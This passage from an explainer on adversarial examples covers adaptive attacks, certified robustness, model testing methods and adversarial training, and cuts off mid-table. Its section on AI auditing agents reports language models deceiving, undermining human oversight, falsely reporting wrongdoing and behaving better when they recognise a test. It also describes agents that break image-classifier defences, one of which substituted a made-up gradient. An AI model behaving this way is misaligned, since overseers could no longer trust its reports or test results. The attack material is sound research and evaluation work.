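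Some defences on RobustBench show these signs. One, built on top of another defended network, had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from the underlying network reduced it to 64.20%. This seven-point loss is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on the leaderboard. Another defence's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients, from 30 starting points.

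### Fitting the attack to the defence

A defence can also withstand a standard attack without showing any of the warning signs, because the attack has the wrong objective. Suppose the X-ray company adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack that considers only the classifier will produce images that the detector catches. An adaptive attacker searches within the budget for the x′ with the largest value of

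L(x′, y) − c · S(x′)

where S(x′) is the detector's measure of suspicion and c sets how much weight to give it. If the defence involves random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. The tester should begin by reading the code to find out which part of the defence is supposed to stop the attack, and then design the attack around that part.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye and colleagues, examined nine defences and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some masked them with operations like rounding, some with randomness, and others with computations so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

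Many researchers then began to include adaptive attacks when they published a defence. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried to include such attacks, and circumvented all of them. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini and colleagues report that later analysis showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

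Croce and colleagues argue instead that standard attacks are mostly enough if one restricts the kinds of defence under test. RobustBench generally accepts only models whose gradients are not zero almost everywhere, that use no randomness, and that run no search procedure when they classify an image. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which have changed the order at the top of its CIFAR-10 list. One model would be first with 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, but it is second with 73.10% because an adaptive attack approximated the gradient of an operation its designers had added. This correction of about two points suggests that the standard test works fairly well for the types of model RobustBench accepts. It isn't evidence about the types RobustBench excludes, so testing those still requires an adaptive attack.

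### Handing the work to AI agents

*AutoAdvExBench* measures how much of this work language models can do on their own. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described varied defences and came with code. After hours of work, they got the defences from only 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code, the budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

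The agents worked in four stages: run the defended model, make it possible to compute a gradient, try FGSM, and extend it to PGD. Of the 51 real defences, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. Most of the failures came before any attack started. Many defences altered the image with complicated Python code that the agent could not convert to the required form, and others contained a step with no straightforward gradient. Where FGSM failed, the agent's gradient was useless, in one case because the agent had replaced a difficult operation with a made-up gradient that just added up the pixels. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. Giving the agents the paper describing the defence didn't help.

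Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported better results in the conference version that July, with their best combination of agents breaking 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching ones. Most of the improvement from Sonnet 3.5 to the newer Claude Opus 4 showed up only on the real defences, where the share broken rose from 13% to 30%, compared with a rise from 75% to 79% on the teaching defences.

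Newer models have since overtaken the ones those figures describe. The public logs in Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* stop at Sonnet 3.7, and research from 2026 suggests that agents can now do more of the work. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised new attack algorithms for language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) has agents audit clinical systems, with FGSM as the main gradient-based test. An audit that stopped at FGSM would miss any further weaknesses that PGD and an adaptive attack might find. Cost is no longer much of a reason to omit those attacks, since even the early agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

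### Proving that no small change will work

Unlike a failed attack, a proof, or certificate, rules out every attack within a given budget. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave a way of obtaining one that works even for large networks, called randomised smoothing. The model's owner makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. If a class has a probability q of more than one half under this noise, no change with an ℓ2 length below

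R = τ · z(q)

can alter the smoothed model's answer. Here z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the majority cannot switch.

For the two-feature model at (0.6, 0.4), with τ = 0.25, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25 × √5 ≈ 0.56. About 70.4% of the noisy copies fall in class 1, and z(0.704) is 0.537, so the certified distance R is 0.25 × 0.537 ≈ 0.134. This equals the actual distance from (0.6, 0.4) to the boundary, 0.3/√5. For a neural network, the certified distance is usually shorter than the actual distance.

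In practice, the owner doesn't know q and has to estimate it cautiously. If 704 of 1,000 copies fall in class 1, the owner can be 99.9% confident that q is at least about 0.66, which certifies a distance of only 0.10. With 100,000 copies and the same share, the distance rises to 0.13, but each answer then takes 100,000 runs of the model.

The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have one too. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate covers the chosen distance. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a hospital that runs the network once per image to save time loses it.

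The certified distance may also be far too short. Changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 X-ray by 8/255 produces a change of length about 7. With τ = 0.25, the certified distance is only about 0.95 even when all 100,000 copies agree, which covers a change of roughly 1/255 to every pixel. More noise would allow a longer distance, but it would make the X-ray harder to read.

Other methods avoid random sampling, but they also reduce accuracy. One model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 32.64%, so a better attack could lower it further by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

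### The best results and their cost

The leading models on RobustBench do much better under attack than an ordinary network, whose robust accuracy is zero at these budgets. The table compares these leading models with the best undefended models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found on public leaderboards. The CIFAR-10 figures are from April 2026. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

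| Data and budget | Robust accuracy of the leading defended model | Its accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy of the best undefended model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 91.00% |

Robust accuracy has improved slowly. The CIFAR-10 model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, about 30 points below the current leader. Most of the leading models were trained on adversarial examples, often with millions of additional synthetic images. Bunzel notes that the newest entry on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best model built since. Bunzel also lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 75.28% under AutoAttack and omits the later correction to 73.10%.

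Papers on defences usually don't compare defended models with undefended ones, so the loss of ordinary accuracy is hard to see. Part of the gap in the table comes from different network designs. Where Bunzel could compare defended and undefended networks of exactly the same design, ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, across both old and recent defences. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover some of the loss. One such combination on RobustBench is 95.19% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but its robust accuracy is 69.71%, four points below the leader's.

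Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose every attack stays within the budget and always fools the undefended model. The defended model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attacks make up more than about 7% of the images on CIFAR-10, 17% on ImageNet or 33% on CIFAR-100. This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which is seldom true. For the X-ray company, a false diagnosis that a dishonest clinic can produce at will may do much more harm than an occasional error, so a defence could be worthwhile even if attacks were far rarer.

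## Finding and explaining a model's faults with adversarial search

Robust accuracy measures how often a model fails under attack, but it doesn't show what else the model gets wrong, or why. Developers can find out with searches much like those used in attacks. They don't have to assume an attacker or limit themselves to small changes to the input, as long as they can tell when an answer is wrong.

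### Undefined behaviour

Wickramasinghe and colleagues write that adversarial samples can help eliminate a model's undefined behaviours, but they don't define the term, which comes from programming. The C standard, for example, places no requirement on a program that reads past the end of an array, so the program may crash, return nonsense or appear to work. The closest equivalent for a model is its behaviour on an input for which neither the specification nor the training data determines the answer.

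Suppose the X-ray company's specification covers all adult chests, but none of the model's training images shows a pacemaker. If the model misreads a chest with a pacemaker, that is an ordinary fault, because the specification covers that case. The specification doesn't cover an X-ray of a knee, but the model will still return a probability of pneumonia for one. That answer is neither right nor wrong until the company decides whether the model should reject such images.

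Ordinary test sets miss many inputs of both kinds. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data as a test set, so it has the same gaps as the training set. It is also too small to catch rare faults. If one image in 100,000 triggers a fault, a test set of 1,000 images has about a 1% chance of containing one. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) compare this to testing a program that fails only on one particular number out of billions. A search has better odds because it can keep each change that brings the model closer to failing.

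### Differential testing

Differential testing can find errors without labeled inputs. The tester gives the same input to several models built for the same task and looks for disagreements. If one model answers "pneumonia" and another "healthy", at least one is wrong, provided the question has an answer.

The two-feature model has the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. Suppose another team trained a model with the score 1.4x₁ − 1.3x₂ − 0.1. Both put (0.6, 0.4) in class 1. To make them disagree, the tester moves the input in the direction that lowers the first model's probability of class 1 relative to the second's. Here that means lowering both features. At (0.25, 0.05), the first score is −0.05 and the second is 0.185, so only the second model still puts the input in class 1, though the scores don't show which model is right.

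DeepXplore runs this search on neural networks. It starts from an input that all the networks put in the same class, picks one network j at random, and changes the input to increase

Σ pₖ(x) − λ₁ · pⱼ(x) + λ₂ · n(x)

The sum is of the other networks' probabilities for the original class, and pⱼ is the chosen network's probability for that class. The last term, n, is the output of a neuron, a small unit inside a network that computes a number from the numbers it receives. DeepXplore picks a neuron that no test input has yet activated, which means its output has not yet risen above a set threshold. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms.

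The neuron term is meant to make the tests more varied. Pei and colleagues define the neuron coverage of a set of tests as the share of neurons it activates. They modelled this measure on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run. Code coverage is nearly useless for networks. Ten random inputs ran all the code of every network they tried but activated at most 34% of the neurons.

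DeepXplore kept its inputs realistic by only making images brighter or darker, covering part of them with a rectangle, or adding black specks like dirt on a lens. In Android apps, it could only add entries to the file that lists an app's components and permissions, so the app would keep working. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three each for handwritten digits, photographs, driving, PDF files and Android apps. Starting from 2,000 inputs, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. In one case, slightly darkening a picture of a road made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. They also used the inputs they found to retrain networks and to trace mislabelled training images.

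These counts can include the same fault many times because, as Pei and colleagues point out, tiny changes to one such input can produce many more with the same cause. When they gave the neuron term more weight in a test on digits, they found fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871), but the images were more varied.

Differential testing also can't find a mistake that all the models share. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely for networks built independently, but that seems optimistic, given how often adversarial examples transfer between networks. The method can also fail when models are nearly identical. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two networks whose training sets differed by a single image.

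### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program randomly altered inputs until something breaks. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps any input that makes the program do something new, and alters it further. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, adapted this method to neural networks. Their tool repeats four steps:

1. Pick an input from a collection, favouring recent additions.
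2. Alter it at random, for example by adding noise to an image.
3. Run the network and report the input if it meets a condition that the tester set, such as an invalid number in the output.
4. Add the input to the collection if the network's internal values are farther than a set distance from all those recorded so far.

Odena and Goodfellow deliberately trained a digit classifier with a poorly implemented loss calculation. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset caused a numerical error. In each of ten runs, the fuzzer found an input that did, while ten runs of random search, with 100,000 samples each, found none. A gradient attack would have been hard to set up, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an output is to becoming invalid. Because the fault was planted, the experiment shows that fuzzing can find such errors but not how common they are.

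Another experiment tested a common practice, storing a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Odena and Goodfellow cut a digit classifier from 32 bits per number to 16, and the two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. For 70% of the images it tried, the fuzzer then found an altered version on which the two classifiers disagreed, while random search with the same number of changes found none. The fuzzer could change each pixel value by up to 0.4 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, almost thirteen times the X-ray company's limit. Odena and Goodfellow argue that nearly all the altered digits still had a clear class.

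### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing needs only one model. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, often none, and checks for that effect. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for the original input. *Datamorphic Testing (2019)* gives the example of a program that computes sines, which should return the same value for x and π − x. Similarly, face recognition software that recognises someone should still do so after glasses are added to the picture. A survey, *Machine Learning Testing (2019)*, describes a version for self-driving cars, in which the steering angle should stay about the same when the weather in the image changes.

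A test can also check that the output changes only in the expected direction. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models (2026)* uses rules such as "raising a patient's age by ten years must not lower the output", with a small tolerance. If the output is the predicted risk of dying in hospital and the tolerance is 0.02, a drop from 0.30 to 0.22 breaks the rule.

Whether a broken rule is a bug depends on the rule. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning (2021)* separates properties that an algorithm must have from those that people merely expect. A model without randomness must give the same answer when run twice on the same image, so a difference points to a mistake in the code. The age rule is only an expectation, and a violation might reflect something true about the patients in the data. Passing these tests doesn't prove much either, since a model that always gave the same answer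 would pass many of them.

### Whether neuron coverage tracks real faults

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to neuron coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. If higher coverage meant that a set of tests found more faults, developers could use coverage to measure how thorough their tests were and stop when it was high enough.

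Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified PGD and another gradient attack by adding a term that rewarded spreading activity across a network's neurons, then generated 2,095 sets of 100 images each. Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attacks' success rate, only two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

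The results from Harel-Canada and colleagues are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal, but weaker evidence about coverage as a measure. They counted only successful attacks as defects, and an attack that must also activate more neurons has less freedom to mislead the model, so some loss of success is unsurprising. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term that rewards coverage to 35% with the largest weight on it. They claim only that raising coverage for its own sake can make tests worse, not that coverage is useless.

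In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a new measure to address these weaknesses, based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found that it also has problems. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so measured coverage falls even though more has been tested. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring tests that don't raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%.

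Kim and colleagues also object that researchers have judged coverage almost entirely by adversarial examples, although developers make many other mistakes, such as choosing bad training settings. They recommend testing against real faults, or against artificial ones until someone assembles a good collection of real ones. In a small trial, they made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and the same images, altered by an attack but still classified as before by the original model, exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the trial shows that an attack can produce useful tests without causing errors in the original model.

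### Explaining an alarm by finding the smallest change

A search can also help explain a decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would reverse it. Wickramasinghe and colleagues use this to explain alarms from RX-ADS, their intrusion detector for the network that connects a car's electronic controllers. An intruder could run the same search to evade the detector.

RX-ADS divides the network traffic into short, overlapping windows and records features of each, such as the number of messages, different sender IDs and lost replies. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it, learns only from normal traffic. It rebuilds unfamiliar records badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. Wickramasinghe and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9999% of the training records fell within it. With fewer than a million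 records, this threshold is effectively the largest error in the training data, so one odd record could determine it.

To explain an alarm about a record x′, the search looks for the record x″ that minimises

‖x′ − x″‖², subject to error(x″) ≤ threshold

Each feature must also stay within the range seen in training. Suppose each record has two features, the share of urgent messages and the share of lost replies, and the autoencoder rebuilds every record as (0.1, 0.2). An alarm goes off when the squared error exceeds 0.01. A record of (0.9, 0.3) sets it off. The nearest record that doesn't is about (0.20, 0.21), so the search lowers the first feature by about 0.70 and the second by only about 0.09. An engineer would conclude that the high share of urgent messages was the main reason for the alarm.

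Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested RX-ADS on recorded traffic from a Kia Soul and a Hyundai Sonata. One attack flooded the network with messages carrying the most urgent ID, 0000, and the other sent random IDs and contents. RX-ADS classified all the Kia records correctly. On the Hyundai data, its accuracy was 99.47% for the flood and 99.19% for the random messages, while two earlier detectors reached at most 97.9% and 98.0%, respectively. These figures probably overstate its accuracy somewhat, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues reported results for the window sizes that worked best and raised the threshold for the Hyundai data so that normal windows between bursts of attack messages would pass.

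Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that the explanations matched published descriptions of the attacks. For the flood, the largest changes included the number of messages with ID 0000, and for the random messages in the Hyundai, they included the number of different IDs. The test was easy, because whoever staged the flood had inserted messages with ID 0000. A harder test would be to give engineers alarms with unknown causes and see whether the explanations helped. Even a correct explanation describes what the detector responds to, which may differ from what went wrong in the car.

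### Faults or fragile features

This kind of explanation works for car traffic because every feature has a name. In a photograph, the smallest change is usually a faint pattern that means nothing to people. An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggests that such patterns are more than noise.

They chose a target class for each photograph in a training set and altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The second dataset in the table is a simplified version of ImageNet.

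| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed target class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had been noise, or quirks of the first network, they would not have helped the new network recognise real cats. The last row is the most convincing because, if every dog in the training pictures is labelled "cat", a network that learns the shape of a dog will get real dogs wrong. The new network must have relied on the faint patterns, which must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

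Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but non-robust features. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative within the budget. For example, if a feature has an average of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 1.5, it ends up at −0.7. Another feature might start at 0.6 and drop only to 0.5. Ordinary training doesn't account for attacks, so it doesn't favor the second feature for being more robust.

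This also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The first network's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that learned the most from these pictures.

The explanation given by Ilyas and colleagues has drawn objections. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images. So some adversarial examples do seem to be bugs, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes. Gabriel Goh showed that, when the target classes are random, a little of the accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the altered pictures. Such leakage can't explain the result with fixed target classes, where the robust features point to the wrong answer. Goh also noted that the formal definition would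 count a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on such mixtures would not have done well on ordinary photographs, but they concede that their definition doesn't fully capture the idea.

The experiment means that when a tester finds an adversarial example, the model may be using a real pattern that its owner would prefer it to ignore, and there may be no mistake in the code or the data.

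### AI agents that audit language models

Language models have no short list of classes to compare, so developers now use other language models to search for unwanted behaviour. According to *ANCHOR (2026)*, Marks and colleagues developed auditing agents that looked for deception and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before its release. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that lets other researchers run similar audits. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an AI agent invents the details, plays the user over many turns, and simulates the results of any software the tested model tries to use. Petri also does a first analysis of the transcripts. According to the announcement, *Petri*, the UK AI Security Institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

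The first large trial of the audit tool Petri covered 14 models and 111 starting instructions. *Petri* (Marks, 2025) lists deception, undermining of human oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse among the behaviours the trial brought out. *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (Holguin, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest rates of problematic behaviour, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 were more deceptive. Anthropic called the results preliminary, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

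Some of the models tested in the trial also reported harmless actions as wrongdoing, apparently because the scenario read like a story about a scandal. An auditor can raise false alarms too, and these matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a real fault, and the auditor catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the other 990. It flags about 59 conversations, of which only 9 contain a real fault.

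Audits can also miss faults. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or play along with an obviously invented plot. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and introduced measures to make scenarios more realistic. *ANCHOR* argues that existing auditors underestimate the risk of deliberate misuse because they often refuse to play a malicious user or fail to bring out the harmful behaviour. Researchers can measure an auditor's misses and false alarms by planting a known behaviour in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) does this with models trained to hide the planted behaviour.

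### From a found fault to a confirmed bug

After a search produces candidates, most of the remaining work is deciding which of them are bugs. Suppose the X-ray company runs a metamorphic test that darkens 1,000 X-rays of healthy chests by 10%, and the model changes its answer to "pneumonia" on 30 of them.

The tester first saves the 30 images and the exact version of the model, then runs the model on the images again. A language model's answers vary, so the tester repeats the whole conversation many times and reports how often the behaviour appears. Next, a radiologist who hasn't seen the model's answers reads the darkened images. If four are too dark to read, the specification may not cover them, and the company would then have to write a rule before anyone could call the model's answers on those images faults.

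That leaves 26 images. The tester looks for the smallest amount of darkening that still changes each answer, and for something the images have in common. Perhaps 24 come from portable machines, and the code that prepares those images turns all the darkest greys black. To check whether this may have caused the errors, the tester corrects only that code and reruns the 24 images, along with new images from portable machines. If the errors disappear, the company has confirmed that a single bug caused all 24. If they remain, the cause may be a gap in the training data or a fragile feature.

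The company should also find out how often hospitals send images this dark, since that determines how urgent the repair is. It can add the 24 images to the tests it runs before every release, to catch the bug if a later change brings it back. The other two errors need a separate explanation.

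## Training on adversarial inputs

A developer can search for small changes to inputs that mislead a model, then add the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Doing this once achieves little, because different changes will mislead the retrained model. Adversarial training therefore repeats the attack at every training step.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that established PGD as the standard test, replaced the loss on each example with the largest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

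min over θ of the average of [ max L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within the budget of x ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Neither has an exact solution for a neural network, so the training loop approximates both:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run K steps of PGD on each image to raise the loss.
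3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered images and their original labels, and take one training step.
4. Discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

Changing the parameters in step 3 also changes which x′ is worst. For smooth functions, a theorem by Danskin shows that the step still works, because the gradient at the worst x′ points in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks aren't quite smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily anyway. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were all close together, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find much worse inputs.

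In one CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training used seven PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training also required a large enough network. Small networks that could learn to classify handwritten digits with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

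An ordinary training step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to get the gradient. Each attack step adds another pair, so K attack steps multiply the computation by about K + 1. This is a slight overestimate, because the attack needs the gradient only for the image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count an ordinary training step as the work of three forward passes and an attack step as the work of two. Ten attack steps and one training step then take the work of 23 forward passes instead of 3, or about eight times as much. TRADES, the variant they used, needs a few more passes and takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

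### What the training does to a linear model

For the two-feature classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Let y be +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0, and call y times the score the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. An attacker with budget r can lower it to

worst-case margin = margin − r · (|w₁| + |w₂|)

With weights of 2 and −1, the point (0.6, 0.4) has a worst-case margin of 0.3 − 3r, as before. Adversarial training of this model amounts to using the worst-case margin in the loss, and the subtracted term pushes every weight towards zero.

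How far a weight falls depends on how much its feature contributes. Suppose there are only two training examples, (0.6, 0.4) in class 1 and (0.2, 0.6) in class 0, and r = 0.15.

| Score | Margin on both examples | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2x₁ − 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The second model ignores x₂ and does worse without an attack but better under one. The two classes differ by 0.2 in x₂, so with the boundary halfway between them, each unit of weight on x₂ adds 0.1 to the margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.15. Each unit of weight on x₁ adds 0.2 and lets the attacker subtract 0.15, so x₁ is still worth using. Ilyas and colleagues would call x₂ a useful but non-robust feature.

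Shrinking both weights by the same factor would not help, because the margin would shrink along with the attacker's effect on it. A fixed penalty on large weights applies however well the model is doing, whereas in adversarial training an example's effect on the weights fades once its worst-case margin is large.

### Choosing the budget and the number of steps

The perturbation budget used in training should be at least as large as the one in the threat model. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a budget of 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after attacks exceeded that limit.

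A budget can also be too large. In the example with two training points, a budget above 0.2 lets an attacker turn both into the same input, so no classifier can get both right. Well before that point, a larger budget makes the model stop using some features. Bunzel found that CIFAR-10 models defended with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 had ordinary accuracy an average of 4.0 points lower than undefended networks of the same design. The corresponding loss for a budget of 8/255 per value, reported above, was 7.9 points.

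More attack steps make the inner search more accurate but take more computation. Ten steps of 2/255 have become common for a budget of 8/255. Repeating the attack from several starting points is useful in testing but unnecessary in training, because each image gets a new random start every time it comes up.

### Weighting accuracy against stability

A developer can also decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two groups. Some are inputs it already gets wrong. The rest are inputs it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary that an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

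L(p(x), y) + β · max D(p(x), p(x′)) over all x′ within the budget

Here p(x) is the model's output for x, and D measures how much two outputs differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is large if a small change to the image alters the output, whether or not the original output was right. The weight β balances the two terms. D is smallest when x′ = x, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image.

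Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of about 8/255:

| β | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each point of ordinary accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in accuracy under attack. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 loses 4.3 points of ordinary accuracy and gains 18.2 under attack, while raising it from 1 to 5 loses 5.3 points and gains only 6.0. The tradeoff varies by task: on handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 gained 4.6 points under attack and lost only about a quarter of a point of ordinary accuracy. The X-ray company should therefore make a table like this with its own images before choosing a value.

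### Extra and generated data

The second term of TRADES doesn't contain the label y, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes *robust self-training*, in which an ordinary model labels the extra images and the robust model then trains on them along with the labelled ones.

Most recent gains have come from training on generated images. Developers train a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step, on the same dataset and then use it to generate millions more images. Bartoldson and colleagues mixed seven generated images with every real one. Their best network trained on 500 million images, drawn from about 300 million different ones, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy, the highest in the CIFAR-10 table above. Another of their networks trained only on generated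 images and still reached 71.7% robust accuracy, with 93.27% accuracy on unaltered images.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that adding more generated images helped less when the images were poor, and that computation was then better used on a larger network. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also used the diffusion model's internal activations, training the classifier to produce similar activations on attacked images. This improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The diffusion model is not used after training, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

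### Robust overfitting

Developers often train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images seldom gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this habit is harmful in adversarial training. After a certain point, the network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images, which they call robust overfitting. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

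| Dataset | Best during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the training procedure first reduced its step size, about halfway through. Ordinary accuracy can hold steady while robust accuracy falls, so a developer has to attack a separate set of validation images throughout training and keep the version that does best on them. The X-ray company would need three groups of patients: one for training, one for choosing the version and one for the final test. If it used the test images to choose the version, its measured robust accuracy would be too high.

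Stopping early also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES was reported to reach 56.6% robust accuracy, which people took for a large advance over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from plain PGD training by stopping at the right time, and when they let TRADES run to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. They found the same for nearly all the other recent improvements. A fair comparison of two defences therefore requires that both developers chose the stopping point in the same way.

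Of the usual remedies for overfitting that Rice and colleagues tried, only extra unlabelled data did better than stopping early, and its results were erratic. Huang and colleagues now consider large amounts of generated data arguably the most effective remedy. This makes sense, since a network that sees most images only once has little chance to memorise them.

### The collapse of one-step training

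Replacing PGD with a single FGSM step would cut the cost of training to about twice the ordinary cost. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tried several versions on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
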